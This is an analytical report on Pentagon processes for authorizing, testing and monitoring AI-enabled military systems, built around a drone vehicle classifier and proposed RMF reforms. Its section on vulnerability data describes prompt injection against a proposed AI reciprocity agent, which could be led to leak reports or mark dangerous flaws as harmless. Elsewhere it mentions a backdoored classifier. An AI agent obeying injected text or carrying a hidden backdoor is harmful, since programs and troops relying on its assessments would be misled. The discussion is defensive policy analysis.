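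A Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a safety case. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work largely as a paperwork exercise.

The usual reply is that someone outside the program should be assigned to challenge the case. For the drone, an operational tester could list conditions that might make the claim false, such as forest cover, snow and painted trucks, and the developers would have to answer each with evidence. The tester, not the developers, would choose the pictures. Kapusta and colleagues require review and acceptance of every case but do not say who should do it, so a program using their method could still choose friendly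 reviewers.

The history of decisions provides another check. At the 5% failure rate assumed earlier, reviewers who caught every bad version would approve 36 versions in a row only about 16% of the time. An unbroken run of approvals would therefore be a good reason to examine a few of the reviews closely, though it would not prove that they were a formality.

The objection is convincing when the same team writes and reviews the assurance case. It is a weaker argument against using assurance cases at all, because developers can be just as selective when they fill in a checklist, and the checklist might not cover pickups. The effort put into a case should depend on the stakes. A model that sorts old training photographs may need only a one-page case.

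### When Directive 3000.09 requires new tests or reviews

Stricter rules apply if the software helps to fire a weapon. The January 2023 edition of DoD Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The running example's classifier labels vehicles for analysts, so it does not make the drone an autonomous weapon. An armed version that fired on any vehicle labeled "military" would be one.

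Under the directive, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be tested again if their operating state changes, for example because of machine learning. Testers must confirm that the weapon still has its safety features and works as intended. Each monthly retraining of an armed drone's classifier could be such a change. The tests don't have to be equally extensive every time, so regression tests might be enough for a routine version, with new flights when those tests reveal different behavior. The Department of Defense requires operational test plans for AI-enabled systems to satisfy the directive wherever it applies.

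Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review before development and another before fielding. Each requires approval from two undersecretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Some human-supervised defensive weapons are exempt. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those officials approved.

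Moving an armed drone from the road to the city would probably require a new review, because the environment is very different. Adding pickups to its targets might too, but retraining it on more pictures of the same road probably would not. But "substantially" has no numerical definition, so 36 small changes could add up to a very different weapon without any one of them triggering a review. FDA's remedy for gradual change, comparing each update with the original as well as the latest version, would help here too.

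The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A waiver could get a useful weapon into the field quickly, but conditions in an emergency are likely to differ from those in the last test.

### Whether the software pathway covers an AI system's life

Programs must plan and budget for repeated tests long before they need them. Programs using the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main process for buying software, write strategies for testing, cybersecurity and support before development begins. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the guidance for these strategies covers what an AI system will need.

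They invented two programs and took both through the same planning steps. One was an AI system that recommends targets from images, radar and intelligence reports, and must work near the front with poor communications. The other was a conventional program for planning fuel-efficient flights. They rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent. The ratings for the targeting system follow.

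| Concern | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The details about AI are in supplementary guidance |
| Data | Partial | No minimum requirements for recording sources, labeling quality or dataset versions |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking a release to its data, model and settings |
| Lifecycle management | Partial | No clear triggers for drift detection, retraining or reauthorization |
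| Human oversight | Partial | No standard point at which someone reviews it |

The same guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner, which suggests that the gaps come from AI's special needs rather than from vague software policy in general. Lugo and Davis warn that a team could treat a major change to a model as an ordinary software update. They add that a program office must know which triggers to ask for, or it may rely on whatever its contractor defines. For example, the drone's contractor could propose retraining only after accuracy fell below 80%, and the program office might have no policy to cite in challenging that figure.

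One person assigned all the ratings, because only one of the two researchers had experience in defense acquisition. The study covers planning and does not examine what real programs did later. Its list of principal documents, from November 2025, does not include Manual 5000.101, in which DoD requires programs to set criteria for new tests after fielding. Instruction 8430.01, with its rule on continuous monitoring of AI performance, came 10 months later. The lifecycle gap may therefore be narrower than the rating implies, but it remains because neither document gives the accuracy at which a program must retest. The drone's team would still have to choose a limit and defend it.

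### Test policy and shrinking oversight

GAO's 2025 report compared the Defense Department's test policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, using digital models of the product, and collecting users' feedback throughout. Policies for buying software and urgently needed equipment included some of these practices, but policies for the two acquisition pathways that account for most weapons spending largely did not. Even good test policies depend on people with the time and skill to apply them.

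GAO examined weapons in general, not AI, but its findings matter for models that need regular retesting. Officials from nearly half of the eight programs it reviewed said they had not asked testers for advice on the acquisition strategy, the document that sets out how a program will buy and support its system. Air Force testers described cases in which getting data and models from a contractor took an extra year of negotiation, a period in which the drone's developers would produce 12 new classifiers.

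The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. It accepted that its test policies needed updating but said changes to acquisition policy had to come first. The Navy rejected a recommendation to require formal agreements for continuing user feedback, because its policy already tells programs to work with fleet operators. GAO replied that this policy was not equivalent to requiring formal agreements. While GAO was finishing the report, the secretary of defense ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. GAO did not assess the effects of that order.

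DOT&E had already lost many of its people after the secretary told it in May 2025 to cut its staff and drop any work that the law does not require. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the reorganization streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list. Staff members told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both, and that this increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The end of work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

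These are the views of people whose office had just suffered cuts, and GAO's summary does not identify a weapon that reached troops with an undetected fault because of the cuts. Even so, an official with eight programs like the drone's, each producing 12 classifiers a year, would have almost two new versions to consider every week. A small drone program might not be on DOT&E's list, in which case its service's test agency would do most of the checking.

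Outsiders now have less information to judge the effects. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the office removed all its public reports from its website, and that two members of Congress wrote to the secretary in August 2026 to demand an explanation. The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money. Some weapons data should stay secret, but without even summary results, Congress and the public have a harder time learning whether testers found a problem and whether anyone fixed it.

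The CDAO's Responsible AI Division, the Pentagon's AI oversight office, is supposed to build trust in AI through testing and monitoring, but only three of its 10 positions are filled. Citing GAO's October 2026 study, Bot Mutiny reports that a 2023 memo authorized the positions, including one for an AI ethicist, and that the CDAO was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it reorganized. The department moved the CDAO under the undersecretary for research and engineering in August 2025. According to GAO, the CDAO had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary.

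The department's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet. CDAO officials said other priorities had come first, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four defense organizations told GAO that they had faced problems during this gap that collaboration could have helped solve. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. According to EconoTimes, four respondents in GAO's survey of 10 AI uses said no requirements for their system matched the department's responsible-AI principles.

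The department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs. A charter would be easy to write and could prevent another long gap between meetings. Staffing is harder, because anyone who helps the drone's program choose an accuracy limit or reviews its assurance case needs skills that AI companies also want.

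## Judging the proposed reforms

Congress, the Department of Defense and outside researchers have proposed changes to how the department approves software, but they disagree about what is wrong. Some think the RMF is sound but officials carry it out badly. Others think it is too slow, or that it examines too little of what makes an AI system fail. Each diagnosis calls for a different remedy. A directory of authorizing officials would help if the drone's program waited a year because it could not find the right one, but it would not keep the classifier from labeling the militia's pickups as civilian.

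### Three diagnoses

The written RMF already provides for much of what its critics want. NIST tells organizations to tailor its catalogue of more than 1,000 controls to each mission, and continuous monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014. Carroll finds that in practice some officials demand several hundred controls before the first approval. Programs rarely achieve continuous monitoring, so officials fall back on authorizations that last one to three years. Some offices mark their blank forms as sensitive information. Intelligence agencies are subject to the same law, but Carroll reports that they can move faster because they have flatter organizations, a single process and shared computing services with stable funding. She gives no approval times, but if the comparison holds, much of the fault lies in how the military organizes the work. The best reply is that a framework may still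 be badly designed if a large department has failed to carry it out for over a decade, especially if it needs more skilled assessors than exist.

Katie Arrington, then the department's acting chief information officer, blamed the process itself. She said in 2025 that she was "blowing up the RMF", because software changes with every patch while an ATO describes one version. On this view, even a careful review does harm if it takes months. The manager in Carroll's drone-swarm case submits a package that may be out of date before anyone reads it. Carroll also quotes an Amazon Web Services employee who said that long approvals keep the company from providing more secure designs in its government clouds. This diagnosis lacks baseline data on how long each stage takes, so nobody can say how much of the time is wasted.

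The third diagnosis would hold even if the drone's authorizing official had unlimited expert staff and could finish all seven steps in a day. The assessor could check every control perfectly, and the classifier would still label 70 of the militia's pickups as civilian, because no RMF task requires anyone to measure accuracy. Defenders of the framework can fairly answer that it was built for cybersecurity and that testers and mission owners handle other risks. But GAO's survey found that some offices had not identified the operational risks of their AI, so the rest of the system does not reliably catch what the RMF leaves out.

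All three diagnoses can apply to the same drone, so a good way to judge a reform is to ask whether it would have shortened the year of waiting, caught the 70 pickups, or done neither.

### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

The CSRMC has five phases. Engineers plan a system's security in the design phase and put it in place in the build phase. Testers try to break it in the test phase. In the onboard phase, staff switch on automated monitoring as the system enters service. During operations, they watch dashboards and respond to alerts.

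Four of the ten tenets are meant to reduce repeated work: automation, shared services, reciprocity, and a focus on the most important controls. Another four concern defending systems in operation: continuous monitoring, the ability to keep working under attack, security tests based on likely threats, and a near-real-time view of risk for the people responsible. The remaining two are training and DevSecOps. In practice, the authorizing official for the drone's ground station might learn of a missing patch within minutes instead of at the annual review.

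Read literally, the order of the phases would let the first drones reach a unit before testers had finished testing them. According to the Department of War, engineers implement the secure design as a system reaches initial operating capability, which normally means that the first units can use it. Comprehensive testing comes before full operating capability, the point at which every planned unit has the system. The wording may just be loose, since the department's manual on developmental testing still requires security tests before every authorization decision.

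The department has reported activity but no results. In 2026, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told a conference in Baltimore that the overhaul of the RMF and the ATO process had begun, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. She said the new process would have reciprocity as a foundation and would use commercial tools. Most critics of the RMF would agree with her statement that "compliance does not equal security".

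Carroll considers the construct the most comprehensive reform so far but too recent to evaluate. She expects it to help most with cloud-hosted applications that fit the department's shared services, and leaves open whether it will help systems such as drones. The published outline does not cover whether a model is accurate.

### Deadlines and appeals under section 1521

Congress tried to change officials' incentives with section 1521 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act. Carroll lists its main parts as mandatory timelines, an expedited review and appeal for delayed authorizations, a way to escalate stalled cases, and written reasons for delay. The department must also report to Congress twice a year on ATO decisions, denials and the qualifications of its workforce. She considers section 1521 the only reform that directly changes who is accountable for delay.

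The section covers less than that description implies. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says the timelines cover "cloud-hosted platforms, services, and applications". The drone's developers might benefit if they train the classifier in a cloud, but the deadlines probably would not cover the onboard computer. The expedited review may apply more broadly, since AFCEA says it covers hardware as well as software. The House's version of the bill left the department to set its own time limits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’26 Defense Policy Bill Takes Aim at Speed*. If the final law does the same, the department could comply even with a limit of 300 days.

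A deadline also shortens only the part of the process it covers. Suppose the drone's program spends eight months finding an official and learning the requirements, one month preparing the package and three months in the queue. If the clock starts when a complete package arrives, a 60-day limit shortens the total from 12 months to 11. An official under pressure could also return the package as incomplete on day 59 and restart the clock. The department can prevent this by starting the clock at the program's first request and recording every return.

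The reports may be more valuable than the deadlines. They could provide the first baseline for ATO decisions, if the department records dates for each stage and separates first approvals from updates. They could also show whether officials were meeting the deadlines by refusing more systems. No report under the section appears to be public yet, so there is no evidence on whether the section has changed anything.

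### Software Fast Track and liability after the fact

Arrington started the Software Fast Track initiative in spring 2025 to replace much of the manual review of commercial software. A vendor would supply a software bill of materials and an assessment by an outside firm. Automated tools would check this evidence, and a government official would still decide whether to accept the risk. The initiative is separate from the Air Force's 2019 fast-track ATO, which Carroll describes as a quicker route for applications on already secure cloud infrastructure.

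Fast-track approval could shorten the wait for a company whose product many units want, because assessors would examine the same evidence only once. But a vendor that chooses and pays its own assessor has a reason to pick a lenient one. A bill of materials also reveals little about a trained model. It would list the image-processing library in the drone's classifier, but not which training pictures had false labels. The department does not appear to have published how long fast-track approvals take or how many serious flaws they miss.

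The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the department, proposed a larger change for companies new to the defense market. Its *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation*, published in January 2025, recommends dealing with cybersecurity risk after a product enters use instead of before. Vendors would compete on performance and price, move toward compliance over time, and face liability if something went wrong.

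Carroll makes this proposal sound broader than it is by summarizing it as skipping compliance before authorization entirely. The Defense Innovation Board limits the idea to nontraditional vendors. It also asks for time limits on ATO applications, wider use of FedRAMP standards and more continuous authorizations, all of which depend on someone reviewing a product at some point. The Board's evidence is thin. It cites the European Union to show that advance checks restrict competition, but the article it relies on is about competition rules for digital platforms, which have little to do with military cybersecurity.

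Carroll's main objection is that a financial penalty cannot undo the loss of sensitive data. The objection is at least as strong for the drone. If a startup sold the unit a classifier with a hidden backdoor and the militia used it to hide an attack, a fine would not bring back anyone killed, and the startup might not have the money to pay. The government would also have to prove which version was flying and what had caused the error, which would require monitoring records that many programs lack. Liability makes more sense for a tool whose failures are visible and repairable, such as one that schedules training flights.

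Smaller incentives would be easier to enforce. Carroll suggests bonuses for contractors that respond quickly to newly discovered threats, automatic removal of systems whose owners ignore known flaws, and cybersecurity report cards that follow contractors and program managers to their next jobs. These are all meant to improve security. The same contract could also pay a bonus for finding and fixing drops in accuracy, but she does not propose this.

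### Public requirements and shared formats

Carroll first recommends that organizations publish which kinds of system each authorizing official may approve and which controls matter most. She compares this to cryptography, in which the method is public and only the key is secret. Telling vendors that a ground station needs encryption does not help an enemy break the encryption. An enemy might learn which safeguards officials treat as less urgent, but the full catalogue of controls is already public.

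Congress has already ordered part of this reform. According to Carahsoft, which sells software to the government, section 1522 of the fiscal 2025 act requires a digital directory of every authorizing official, with contact details and training requirements. In August 2026, Carroll still found no consolidated, accessible directory. Either the department had not built it or the program managers who need it could not see it. The reform is inexpensive and carries little risk, but judging by the earlier order, someone will have to enforce it.

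Second, she recommends putting security evidence into the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a machine-readable format developed by NIST. The drone's team could then send the same scan results to an Air Force official and an Army official without retyping them into different forms. She rejects the alternative of letting each official keep separate forms while AI translates between them, as tax software does for different states, because translation becomes less reliable as the forms diverge.

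FedRAMP is already trying machine-readable evidence and AI-assisted assessment for unclassified cloud services. It names hiring and keeping staff as its greatest risk, so automation has not removed the need for people. A common format would speed up only the exchange of existing evidence. A program could add a field for the classifier's accuracy in the past 30 days, but someone would still have to confirm the labels used to measure it.

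### Automatic reciprocity

Carroll's fifth recommendation would reverse the usual burden of proof. If a system belongs to a defined class and meets the critical controls, an ATO from any military or intelligence official would allow every service to field it. A "no list" would exclude the most sensitive cases, such as nuclear command systems and submarines. An official who wanted to exclude another system would have to argue for adding it to the list.

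Changing the default is more likely to succeed than another instruction to cooperate. In 2024, a House subcommittee wanted to give the service chief information officers 270 days to enforce reciprocity for cloud services, according to Breaking Defense's *House subcommittee pushes for reciprocity guidance for cloud computing* (2024). The final act required the department to write a policy under which officials must accept each other's security analysis. The department had also published a reciprocity playbook that year, but the Defense Innovation Board complained that vendors still found it cheaper to certify a product again than to follow the playbook. Carroll found programs still building new packages in 2026.

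However, automatic acceptance would make one lenient official much more dangerous. Programs already engage in what Carroll calls "authorizing official shopping", looking for someone who has time and asks for less documentation. Suppose there are 24 officials, and each has an independent 5% chance of approving a seriously flawed system. If the program can approach all of them, the chance that at least one approves is

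1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 71%.

An approval that might cover one unit under today's rules could cover every service under automatic reciprocity. Standard critical controls would make officials' decisions more consistent, and a record of every refusal would let the next official see the reasons for it.

The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Carroll's own point that a technology can be insecure in one setting and acceptable in another, because a presumption in favor of fielding means that nobody has to examine the new setting first. For AI, the setting also affects accuracy. The classifier whose "military" labels were right 92% of the time near the front would be right only 19% of the time in the city, yet the city unit would have permission to use it on the first day. Automatic reciprocity would be safer for the drone if it covered only security evidence and the receiving unit still had to test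 the model on its own pictures.

She would rely on continuous AI red teams to find problems after the system had spread. Her difficulty ratings are hard to accept because she rates automatic reciprocity as easy but the red teams it depends on as hard.

The department also cannot remove some delays on its own. A military system that handles highly classified intelligence needs a second authorization from an intelligence official, whom section 1521 does not bind. Carroll therefore thinks Congress or the White House's Office of Management and Budget would have to impose reciprocity on both sides. A drone that combined its pictures with intercepted calls might still be held up waiting for the intelligence official's authorization, even if its military ATO came faster.

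### Whether delay is a security risk

Supporters of faster approval argue that waiting leaves systems open to attack. This is plainly true when an update repairs a known flaw. If an attacker has a daily chance *h* of exploiting the flaw, the chance of at least one successful attack in *d* days is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*d*.

With *h* at 0.5%, a ground station that waits 90 days for its patch has a 36% chance of being attacked successfully, compared with 3% for one that waits seven days. The argument for speed is weaker for updates that don't fix security flaws. For example, updating a classifier to recognize more kinds of truck doesn't fix a flaw, and rushing the update could introduce poisoned training images. Delaying it can still lead to deaths, but that is a harm to the mission and needs different evidence.

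The 0.5% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If AI tools helped attackers raise the daily chance to 2%, the ground station's risk over 90 days would be 84%.

Carroll argues that when software can be updated in the field, fixing flaws after a system enters use can be less risky than delaying the system. That is plausible for the drone's ground station, but she gives no attack rates to support the comparison, and nobody can patch a drone that is out of contact.

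A hurried patch can disable the system it was meant to protect. Carroll describes a similar danger in monitoring, where a security team could accidentally cause an outage if it has administrative access to software it does not understand. She gives no figures on how often this happens.

A delay is therefore worthwhile only if someone uses the time to reduce these risks. Suppose an untested patch has a 5% chance of disabling the ground station, and one day of testing cuts that to 2%. If *h* is 0.5%, the day adds half a percentage point to the risk of attack and removes three points from the risk of an outage, so testing is worthwhile if the two events are equally harmful. A second day that cuts the outage risk only to 1.8% adds more risk than it removes, and a day in an official's queue removes none. If *h* rose to 4%, even the first day of testing would add more risk than it removed, and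 the unit should disconnect the station while it tests or install the patch at once.

The claim that delay is a security risk therefore supports shorter queues more than it supports fewer tests. The department has not always distinguished between them. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth said in 2026 that the department now treats barriers in ATOs, testing and contracting as operational risks. Its January 2026 AI strategy includes "barrier removal authorities", according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Using such powers to shorten the queue would get patches to the drone sooner, but using them to cancel the flights that test a new classifier would remove one of the few checks that could catch its mistakes.

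### What AI red teams can and cannot find

Carroll proposes that once a system meets the critical controls, programs should stop treating the remaining controls as a checklist and instead have AI agents red-team the system throughout its life, attacking it as an enemy would. Programs would fund this testing through a fixed share of their budgets or a separate item in their cost estimates. The proposal is attractive because skilled human attackers are scarce and the cATO rules require a penetration test only once a year.

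She cites no trial of such agents on a military system and gives no figures for their cost. A program has some advantages over a real attacker because it can give its own red team extra access, tell the defenders to stand aside, and arrange with the developer to use a model without its normal safeguards. If each test cost $200, weekly tests would cost $10,400 a year, not counting pay for the people who check and fix what they find.

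Checking an agent's findings could take staff a lot of time. Suppose an agent examines 10,000 possible weaknesses, 20 of them real. If it finds 90% of the real ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, it reports 18 real flaws and about 100 false ones. At half an hour each, staff would need 59 hours to sort through them. The program can reduce this work by requiring the agent to demonstrate each attack on a copy of the system. It should not let the agent test attacks on the live ground station, where a successful one could cause an outage.

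Missed flaws are harder to notice. The program could plant 20 flaws and see how many the agent finds. If the agent finds 16 of them, along with eight real flaws, its success rate is about 80%, and perhaps two real flaws remain. This estimate assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange. Running ten copies of the same model would not solve the problem either, because they are likely to miss the same flaws.

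Carroll acknowledges that staff may trust the results too readily and stop thinking for themselves. She answers that assessors already rely on checklists for technology they do not understand, so the fair comparison is with a flawed human process. This comparison is reasonable, but she has no error rates for either process. After 30 weekly reports with no serious findings, an official could easily become more confident than the evidence justifies. A program should therefore have human experts repeat some of the tests and compare the results before it drops any existing check.

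Some of the controls left on the checklist address problems that an agent could not find by attacking the software. It would not discover that a contractor had bribed someone who labels training images, or that nobody had practiced restoring the old classifier. It could usefully add a test that generates thousands of images of disguised trucks and measures how many fool the classifier, but it would have no way of knowing that the militia had taken over ordinary pickups.

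### Vulnerability data in one place

Carroll's fourth recommendation is an AI reciprocity agent that would collect new assessments from across the government and pass them to each system's red team. The military, the intelligence agencies and FedRAMP keep their records in separate databases, and staff copy documents between them by hand. If an assessor found a flaw in a cloud service that the drone's developers use, the agent could alert them the same day, and their red team could check whether the flaw affected their system.

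To do this, the agent would need access to extensive information about weaknesses in government systems. Suppose ten databases each describe the flaws of 100 systems, and each has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. On average, an enemy learns the flaws of ten systems a year. One combined database with the same 1% chance gives the same average, but a single theft exposes all 1,000 systems. A combined database is also a more valuable target, so its chance of being stolen would probably be higher than 1%.

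The agent would also be exposed to prompt injection, because it would read documents written by many contractors. An enemy who inserted a sentence into one assessment might cause the agent to release another system's report or mark a dangerous flaw as harmless. The false marking could be worse, because hundreds of programs might accept it without checking.

To reduce the danger, Carroll would start with unclassified, low-impact systems, permanently exclude nuclear command systems, hide the names of systems and units, have people review exported data, and put a joint task force in charge. Hiding names may not protect an unusual system, because its list of components could identify it. A safer design would send out notices about flawed components and let each program compare them with its own bill of materials. The drone's team would still learn of the flaw in its cloud service, but the central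 agent would not need a complete list of the drone's flaws.

### How the reforms match the failures

Most of these reforms aim to fix slow approval or weak security monitoring. The clearest exceptions are in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May 2026. The bill would require the department to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that materially influences decisions about the use of force. The drone's classifier would probably fall into the second category, although it only labels vehicles for analysts. The new policies would have to set requirements for testing, auditing and "rapid revalidation", which could give programs the clear triggers for retesting that they now lack.

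The same text would have the CDAO create a framework for quickly authorizing AI on the department's shared platforms and would extend a trial of near-real-time monitoring to at least three more weapon platforms. These measures and the text's program for reporting AI incidents relate to all five failures in the table below. But they are proposals, and the summary gives no accuracy limit or deadline for retesting.

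In the table, "yes" means that a reform has a mechanism aimed at the failure, not that anyone has shown it to work. There appears to be no published comparison of results before and after any of the reforms. "Security only" means that the reform would repeat tests against attackers but not tests of accuracy.

| Reform | Slow first approval | Unclear change rules | Weak security monitoring | Absent performance monitoring | Aging test evidence | Missing evidence |
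|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRMC | Partly | Unclear | Yes | No | Security only | Results from any program |
| Section 1521 | Yes, mainly for cloud systems | No | No | No | No | The time limits and the first reports to Congress |
| Software Fast Track | Yes, for commercial software | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Approval times and missed flaws |
| Defense Innovation Board proposal | Yes, for new vendors | No | Partly | No | No | Whether liability makes vendors more careful |
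| Published controls and officials' areas | Yes | No | No | No | No | Time saved |
| Machine-readable evidence | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Time saved and errors in automated forms |
| AI red teams | No | No | Yes | No | Security only | Share of real flaws found in military systems |
| AI reciprocity agents | No, only later approvals | No | Yes | No | Security only | Any trial, even on unclassified systems |
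| Automatic reciprocity | No, only later approvals | No | No | No | No | How often a safe system becomes unsafe in a new setting |
| House proposals for fiscal 2027 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Final wording and whether they become law |
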